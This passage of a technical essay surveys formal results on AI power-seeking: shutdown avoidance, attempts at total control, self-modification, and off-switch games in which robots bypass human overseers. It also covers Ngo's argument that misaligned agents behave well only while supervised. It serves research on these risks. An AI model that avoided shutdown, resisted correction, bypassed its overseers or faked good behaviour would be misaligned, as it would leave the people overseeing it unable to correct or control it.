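E is the average over the reward functions R, and V*(s) is the optimal value of s under each one. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose that each outcome lasts forever and that its reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Death leaves one possible outcome, so its power is 1/2. Going right lets the agent choose the better of two outcomes, which is worth 2/3 on average. An action seeks power compared with another if it leads to states with more power on average.

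"Most reward functions" also has a special meaning. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. Reassigning these numbers to the outcomes in every possible way gives six reward functions. Going right is better for most reward functions if, whatever numbers we start with, at least as many of the reassignments strictly favour right as strictly favour left.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever death has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with the cherry's makes going right the best choice. This swap turns each assignment that favours death into a different one that favours survival, so the first kind can't outnumber the second. In the example, two of the six assignments favour death and four favour survival. The same argument works whenever relabelling some states turns the set of options on one side into part of the set on the other.

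Realistic environments rarely contain exact copies. But if the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the states where it can end up matter, and the condition is easier to meet. Shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that could end up in several other states will therefore avoid shutdown for most reward functions.

Even an ideal agent does not always do best by seeking power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a hub gives access to three final states, while a direct route leads to only two of them. The hub has a power of 3/4 and the direct route has 2/3. But the hub is a detour unless the third state is the best one, so going there is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

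### Agents that choose imperfectly

Turner and Tadepalli asked whether the tendency to seek power depends on the agent choosing optimally. The table below gives the chance that the agent survives under several decision rules, when the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Each of the three middle columns covers two of the six orderings, because the values of the cherry and the apple can be swapped. The satisficing agent picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. The row for softmax choice with λ = 5 is an addition to their examples.

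| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Orderings that favour survival | Orderings that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 2 |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | Almost 100% | 4 | 2 |
| Softmax, λ = 5 | 33% | 76% | 91% | 4 | 2 |
| Satisficing | 50% | 50% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Random choice of outcome | 67% | 67% | 67% | 6 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli state in their summary that two thirds of orderings favour survival for the satisficing agent too. The correct share is one third, or two of the six orderings, and the other four are ties. Their theorem still holds, because no ordering favours death.

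The average chance of survival over the six orderings is exactly two thirds in every row. These rules depend only on the utilities, so across the six orderings the agent chooses each outcome equally often, and two of the three outcomes require it to stay alive. Noise therefore changes which goals lead to survival without changing the average.

The agent in the last row picks its outcome at random and survives two thirds of the time without seeking anything, so this average alone doesn't show that an agent seeks survival. An experimenter could distinguish the two kinds of agent by making them give up some value to survive. If death is worth 5, an optimal agent will give up as much as 5 to get its favourite outcome instead, while the random agent's choice won't depend on the amount.

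The result extends to imperfect agents if their decision rules are retargetable. A decision rule is retargetable from death to survival if some reassignment of the rewards always turns a preference for death into a preference for survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if there are n such reassignments, and they never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many orderings favour survival as favour death. Here n is 2, because death's reward can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's. If going right led to 500 outcomes, n would be 500.

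This covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, even a rule of seeking the worst outcome. It does not cover an agent that goes left whatever its rewards are. A language-model agent that has learned to stop on request, regardless of its task, would also not be covered.

A weaker lean towards stopping has more effect on a noisy agent. Suppose the agent's default policy gives death a probability of 70% and each fruit 15%. With λ = 5, the agent survives only 40% of the time when death is worth 5, so four of the six orderings now favour death. With λ = 1, it survives 97% of the time in the same case, and the original result returns. If a developer relied on such a default, it would stop working as the agent's choices became less noisy.

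### Noise in actions instead of outcomes

All the rules in the table choose among final outcomes, but a deployed agent acts one step at a time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game full of traps where the player has five actions. If only one action avoids death, an agent that picks at random dies 80% of the time.

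An information cost at every step can also reverse the result, just as it led the coding agent to prefer the file that left it no choice. Suppose the three outcomes of the Pac-Man game are worth 10, 7 and 0, λ is 10, and the default treats the available actions equally at each step. If death is worth 7, going right is worth 6.2, and the agent goes right 48% of the time. If death is worth 10, it goes right even less often. The agent therefore favours death in four of the six orderings.

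Errors also affect the result. If an otherwise optimal agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, it is more likely than not to survive under four orderings when staying alive takes up to 68 steps, but under none when it takes 69 or more. Even then, it tries to survive under the same four orderings, which matters to anyone who wants to switch it off.

Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to seek power to grow as training methods improve. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in its rewards can send it elsewhere. GO-EXPLORE, a later algorithm, explores much more of the game, so its rewards have more influence on where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that agents seemed harmless in 2022 because training could not yet teach them the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

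A limited agent may also seek power in a different place from an ideal one. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two states. The first leads easily to either of two outcomes. The second leads to any of three, but two of these each require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal agent has a power of 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. An agent that can't find the rare actions still has 2/3 in the first state but only 1/2 in the second, so it gains more power by going to the first.

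### Agents that learned their goals

Developers train an agent to behave well rather than picking its goal at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that this training still does not rule out many of the goals that lead to power-seeking.

The training-compatible goal set is the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so its behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

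Now suppose the agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it visited in training. Training hasn't restricted the rewards for the states that matter to this choice, so the swapping argument applies again. If shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on better. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states.

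A state is suitable if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. With γ = 0.9, this includes any state the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps, so a more patient agent has more reasons to avoid shutdown.

The proof also requires that no reward is negative. In this model the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can receive other rewards repeatedly, which favours continuing to run. If every state, including shutdown, gave a reward of −1, then at γ = 0.9 running forever would give a total discounted reward of −10, compared with −1 for shutting down. A penalty for each step of thinking could similarly favour shutdown in a deployed agent.

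The theorem treats the reward for each new state as a separate number that training did not determine. Actual goals probably have fewer independent parts. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) considers a reward in Montezuma's Revenge that depends only on how many of each of four kinds of item the player holds. For this reward, the theorem guarantees that at least three times as many reassignments of the item values favour leaving the first room as favour staying. If every screen had its own reward, the guaranteed ratio would be far larger, roughly the number of possible screens outside the room divided by the number inside.

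Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. Turner has warned against taking the first assumption for granted. Turner and Tadepalli explain that reward changes a network's weights during training, but this doesn't ensure that the trained policy will pursue reward in new situations. Their theorem can allow for this, because it requires only a reliable link between the rewards used in training and the policy's later behaviour. Whether swapping two rewards in training would swap the behaviour is an empirical question.

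### What a count of goals leaves out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports fears of an AI takeover. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. So an agent won't always pursue something that would help it achieve its goals, let alone do whatever it takes to get it. The theorems show that many goals favour avoiding shutdown, but this is far from showing that they favour disempowering humanity.

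Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the method of counting reward functions. In it, a developer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within this network but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the Pac-Man game, replacing death with eight dream states leaves ten outcomes, eight of them in Dreamland. If all ten have different rewards, the share of orderings that favour the fruit falls from 67% to 20%.

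A defender of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then the danger would be easy to remove. The defender could instead argue that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. Softmax choice has a similar weakness, since adding a second copy of patch B makes the agent less likely to choose patch A. One could count only differences that might plausibly matter to an agent's goals, and the world outside Dreamland surely has more of these. But this requires an assumption about which goals are plausible, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

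Thorstad's other main objection is that counting reward functions doesn't show which ones training produces. A person might assign 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's values, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the ways to reassign the numbers rank a crime highest, but the person is no more dangerous than before.

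To support the view that training produces better goals than a random draw, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because it is one model's answer to a question, not a choice with consequences. Turner's thesis had already argued that an AI could know what people want without acting on it.

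A stronger reply would have to explain why training favours dangerous goals. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo and colleagues argue that an agent with broad misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would strengthen the misaligned goals behind it. This addresses Thorstad's objection directly, but it explains how misaligned goals would persist, not how often they arise.

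In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith considers the possibility that developers might find it fairly easy to prevent power-seeking in AI. Human evolution often favoured power-seeking and nobody was trying to prevent it, whereas developers can try. Carlsmith nevertheless expects incentives to seek power to arise by default in systems that plan strategically to achieve problematic objectives.

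Another critic is the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who wrote "Instrumental Divergence". According to Thorstad, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering humans could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that we can't show that agents will seek power in any troubling sense without stronger assumptions about what they want.

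### When almost total control is possible

Gallow also points out that some definitions of power make the claim true but uninteresting. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then every agent benefits from having it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney quotes this objection and tries to show that a more informative claim remains.

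Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about, and considers expected utility maximisers whose goals show no prior bias towards any outcome. Such an agent is more likely to choose an option that lets it do everything another option does and more. If the extra ability helps with every possible goal, as more money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits the first case, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

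These results assume that having more options does no harm, which isn't always true of deployed agents. In Microsoft's simulated market, for example, AI buyers did worse when they received more search results.

Most choices also involve trade-offs, in which case there may be no general answer to which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first option, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome, while the first gives it 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking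 of options by power can predict which option agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose.

The prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose an agent faces an equal chance of three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0, one of which is its own shutdown. It can instead try to gain complete control, but if it fails, its operators will shut it down. If it doesn't try, its expected value is 5, whichever outcome has which value. There are six ways to assign the values to the outcomes. If the attempt is more likely than not to succeed, trying is the better choice in all six. If the chance of success is only 10%, trying is still better in four.

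Whether an agent should seek power also depends on its alternatives. If it already has a 90% chance of its favourite outcome, and a failed attempt would lead to shutdown, its worst outcome, it should seek power only if its chance of success is above 90%. Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be harder to predict in a world with many strong competitors, where an agent can't gain total control and pursuing power is risky.

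### The assumption that carries the weight

Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are close to random, and this assumption has far more influence on the prediction than the agent's rationality. Suppose a share w of training runs produces agents that accept shutdown in new situations, while the other runs produce goals in the way that Krakovna and Kramar assume. The chance that a run produces an agent that avoids shutdown is then at least

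(1 − w) · n/(n + 1)

With nine suitable states, this is 90% if w is 0 and 0.9% if w is 99%. Raising the number of states from 9 to 999 increases the 0.9% only to about 1%, so we can't work out the figure from a theorem about the number of options without also knowing w.

Even a 1% chance could be too high, because it applies to a whole training run and not to a single copy of the model. If the run goes wrong, every copy may try to avoid shutdown in the same situation. Tarsney likewise notes that a prediction can be too uncertain to rely on and still be alarming. For example, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

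Turner's thesis includes a method, attainable utility preservation, that changes the agent's goal but not its rationality. The method rewards the agent for its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In a small simulated world, this penalty gave the agent an incentive to accept shutdown. The theorem for ideal agents still holds for the other ways of assigning the same rewards, but this agent's rewards are not assigned in those ways.

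Researchers could test the assumption on language models by training several copies of a model with different rewards for stopping and continuing, then giving them shutdown requests in situations unlike any they saw in training. If each copy's behaviour followed the rewards it was trained on, that would show the training process is retargetable. Estimating w would take many separate training runs with the rewards that developers actually use.

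## When a small imperfection reverses the result

The tendency to seek power survives many kinds of noisy choice, but two other results about idealised agents can fail when the agent or a person makes small mistakes. The first is that an agent able to rewrite its own code will not harm its goal by doing so. The second is that an agent unsure of what people want will let them switch it off.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

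Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that makes two choices at each step: what to do in the world, and which policy to follow from the next step on. Their example is a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. What it does with the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

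| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | What it does with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | Uses it, because every position will then count as perfect |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that its policy stays the same | Is indifferent, because it expects to play as well as before |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking the new policy into account | Leaves it alone, because its successor would play worse chess |

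Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal initial policy loses nothing from being able to modify itself. If a new policy would do worse in some situation the agent could reach, keeping the old one would have a higher expected utility, so switching would not be optimal. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The proof assumes that modifications don't directly affect the agent's utility or its beliefs about the world. The theorem is reassuring only if the original goal was right, because a realistic agent will resist developers who try to correct a wrong one.

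### How a loss of 0.01 can grow to 10

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep this model but let the agent choose slightly badly. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by γ, so it can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. Its initial choice falls short of the best available by at most ε. By step t, the value it loses from then on can be as high as

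min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at step 1. So if the agent can lose up to ε as measured at step 1, it can lose up to ε/γ^(t−1) as measured at step t.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so the agent can earn at most 10. The agent might work perfectly for 66 steps and then turn itself into a program that does nothing forever. Measured from step 67, it loses the full 10, but discounted back to step 1, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted 0.01. The permitted loss grows tenfold roughly every 22 steps, from 0.01 at step 1 to 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45 and the full 10 at step 67. Making the agent a hundred times more accurate only delays the point where it can lose everything to step 111.

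An agent that can't modify itself avoids this decline if it chooses afresh at each step and never falls more than ε short of optimal. An agent that can modify itself loses that protection, because its new policy doesn't have to be nearly optimal. In slides on the paper, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit". Measured from step 1, the agent never loses more than 0.01, so someone who really cares that little about step 67 has no reason to object. But developers may use discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, in which case they would care about step 67 as much as step 1.

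Small errors in an agent's goals, beliefs or discounting do not grow in this way if the agent optimises perfectly. With the correct γ at 0.9, Tětek and colleagues' formulas give these upper limits on the value lost:

| Imperfection | Most the agent can lose, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 short of the best | 0.01 at step 1, and everything from step 67 |
| Utilities wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 at any step |
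| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 at any step |
| A discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 | 0.69 at any step |

A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong beliefs never adopts a policy it rates as worse, so its later choices are as good as its first ones. For the first 49 steps, the limit for wrong probabilities is higher than the limit for imperfect choices.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do so badly. They list ten assumptions:

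- errors never exceed a fixed size;
- the agent can make any modification at any time;
- modifying itself brings no direct reward or penalty and has no direct effect on the world;
- nobody can correct the agent;
- the analysis considers the worst case;
- the utility of each step has an upper limit;
- the agent discounts the future;
- the discounting is exponential;
- the process has no final step;
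- the agent is separate from its environment, so self-modification is a special kind of action.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can correct the agent. If its operators could restore the original version every 20 steps, and that version were within 0.01 of the best each time, the bound would never exceed 0.074.

### What self-modifying agents do in practice

Many coding agents now rewrite their own prompts, tools and code while the underlying language model stays fixed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such agents can improve steadily if they adopt only changes that pass a test. The test compares the gain on tasks the agent used to fail with the possible loss on tasks it used to complete. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and a change improves its results on those tasks enough to add 0.03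 to its overall average reward. If the change shifts the average reward on the other 70% by at most 0.02, the overall gain is at least 0.03 − 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.016.

The guaranteed gains add up over successive changes. If each of 100 tests has at most a 0.1% chance of wrongly approving a change, the total guarantee holds with at least 90% probability. An agent could not pass a test by postponing its failures if the test tasks were long enough to reveal them. The basic guarantee also requires the mix of tasks to stay the same.

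Experiments have found drift, but not the exponential decline of the worst case. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave agents short statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes over safe ones, and let them improve a program over 15 sessions. In the main experiments, the software restored the statement before each session. When the agents could revise it themselves, results got worse for the best-performing values and better for the worst-performing ones. Fifteen sessions may be too few to reveal a slow decline.

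Goals can also drift without any change to the agent's code. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents tended to break their instructions more often over time, particularly when pressed with repeated arguments that appealed to values such as privacy. The constant limit of 0.2 for a slightly wrong goal doesn't apply here, because it assumes the error stays small in every situation.

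Self-modification may also make an agent harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that if an agent can expand without limit the range of models it learns from, a finite number of corrections may no longer carry over to new cases.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the person approve it or switch the robot off.

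Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A rational person who knows the action's value approves it only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot treats the off switch as a source of information about what the person wants.

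Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e, and the robot prefers to act once e exceeds 0.4. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot acts once e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
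| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

In each row, the threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is certain it is right is indifferent between acting and deferring to a person who never makes mistakes, so any human error makes it prefer to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the person's mistakes with softmax choice. If the noise parameter is 5, the person errs 12% of the time when the stakes are 10, so the 60% robot defers and the 90% robot acts. When the stakes are 20, the person errs only 2% of the time and both robots defer. The off switch therefore looks most reliable when the stakes are highest, but only because softmax choice makes large mistakes rare. In another of their examples, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool, and the toddler is no better at judging an emergency than a minor problem.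 Few people would want the car to defer to the toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accordingly defines the problem relative to circumstances, since the desirable behaviour may depend on them.

A designer could strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, but the robot may then defer when acting would be better. If the action really has a 90% chance of being good and the person errs 30% of the time, a robot that believes the chance is 60% will defer and earn 6, when it would have earned 8 by acting.

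### Later versions of the game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot needs only five numbers to choose: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. The robot prefers deferring to acting if the losses the person prevents by rejecting bad actions exceed the gains they give up by rejecting good ones. Approving a bad action doesn't count against the person, because the robot would have taken the action anyway. The robot is therefore willing to defer to someone who approves almost everything, even though deferring then provides little protection.

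Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken person as someone trying to minimise their own utility. In their version, the person's judgement is noisy, and the robot learns what the person wants from a set of stated preferences. Again, a robot that is certain never does best by deferring to an error-prone person. In 1,000 simulations, robots that learned a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that also kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. A small penalty for each message has a similar effect to human error. With any penalty for asking, a robot that is certain prefers not to ask even a perfectly rational person. With a penalty above 0.1, the 99% robot also prefers not to ask.

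The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goal. In their main example, a robot has code for deleting some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

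| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always defers, the person learns nothing about the code. The person's best policy is then to approve the code on version 2.0 and reject it on version 1.0, which earns 1 on average. If the robot instead runs old code without asking and defers only when the code is new, the pair earns an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

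Other researchers change the robot's goals instead of relying on its uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities is enough to make the robot accept correction in an adapted version of this game. One of them penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. The proof depends on the robot having these utilities. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use human oversight if it is limited, a more practical question for teams whose reviewers can't check everything.

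### The theorem of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that removing an imperfection doesn't always bring a system closer to the ideal. According to their theorem of the second best, if one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

A common illustration is a monopoly that pollutes. Suppose buyers will pay 12 − q for the q-th unit of a product, and each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to the neighbours. The best output is 6 units, which gives society a net benefit of 18. A monopolist ignores the damage but restricts output to 5 units to keep the price high, and the net benefit is 17.5. If competition replaces the monopoly and nobody taxes the pollution, output rises to 10 units and the net benefit falls to 10, because the monopolist's restricted output had been offsetting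 most of the harm from the missing tax.

The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. Suppose the action really has a 60% chance of being good, but the robot may be overconfident and believe the chance is 90%:

| Robot's belief | Person's error rate | What the robot does | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | Defers | 6 |
| 90% | 0% | Defers | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | Defers | 4 |
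| 90% | 20% | Acts | 2 |

If the robot in the last row doesn't know how to bypass the person, it can only defer or switch itself off, so it defers and earns 4. Teaching it to bypass the person removes a limit but lowers the result to 2, unless its overconfidence is corrected first. Similarly, players with small memories can cooperate in games of known length where players with large memories would defect.

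Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can improve the result but reduce the person's control. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit, the robot does best by always deferring, and the pair earns 1 on average. When the person sees the full version number, the robot does best by running one kind of code without asking, and the average rises to 1.33. More information can also make the result worse if the person ignores what the robot's decision to ask reveals about the code.

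The theorem also applies to repairing a model. Suppose a real robot is overconfident, doesn't know how to bypass people, and works with a person who errs 20% of the time. The ideal model, with a rational person and a well-calibrated robot, correctly predicts that the robot will defer. If a modeller adds the overconfidence and the human error but not the missing skill, the model wrongly predicts that the robot will bypass the person. The repaired model makes a worse prediction than the ideal one, although more of its assumptions are true. This doesn't always happen, but because it can, a modeller has to test each repair against the robot's actual behaviour.

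### Perturbing the assumptions

These examples suggest a way to check any conclusion drawn from an idealised agent:

1. State the conclusion as something measurable, including when to measure it.
2. Change one assumption slightly, such as by giving the person a 1% error rate, and solve the model again.
3. Halve the change. If the effect roughly halves too, the conclusion is stable near the ideal. If the effect stays the same size, the ideal is a special case.
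4. Find the size of error at which the conclusion fails, and compare it with the error measured in real agents or people.
5. Repeat the check over longer periods and with two changes at once.

For the robot that is 60% confident, a 1% error rate lowers the advantage of deferring only from 4 to 3.9, and the robot keeps deferring until the error rate reaches 40%. But a robot that is 100% confident stops deferring at any error rate above zero.

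In the result on self-modification, the effect of reducing ε depends on when the loss is measured. Halving ε halves the agent's maximum possible loss at step 1, but at step 100, with γ = 0.9, the agent can lose everything whether ε is 0.01 or 0.005.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss a failure. In the table for the overconfident robot, neither the overconfidence nor the 20% error rate alone changes the robot's choice, but together they do. Checking every pair quickly becomes a lot of work, since Tětek and colleagues' ten assumptions form 45 pairs.

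A modeller can save time by looking first for ties and for effects that grow with time. The certain robot was indifferent between acting and deferring to a perfect person, so the smallest error was enough to break the tie. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent is also indifferent to rewriting itself. In Tětek and colleagues' model, a small error can reverse the result without a tie, because dividing by a power of γ makes any fixed error large if the process runs long enough.
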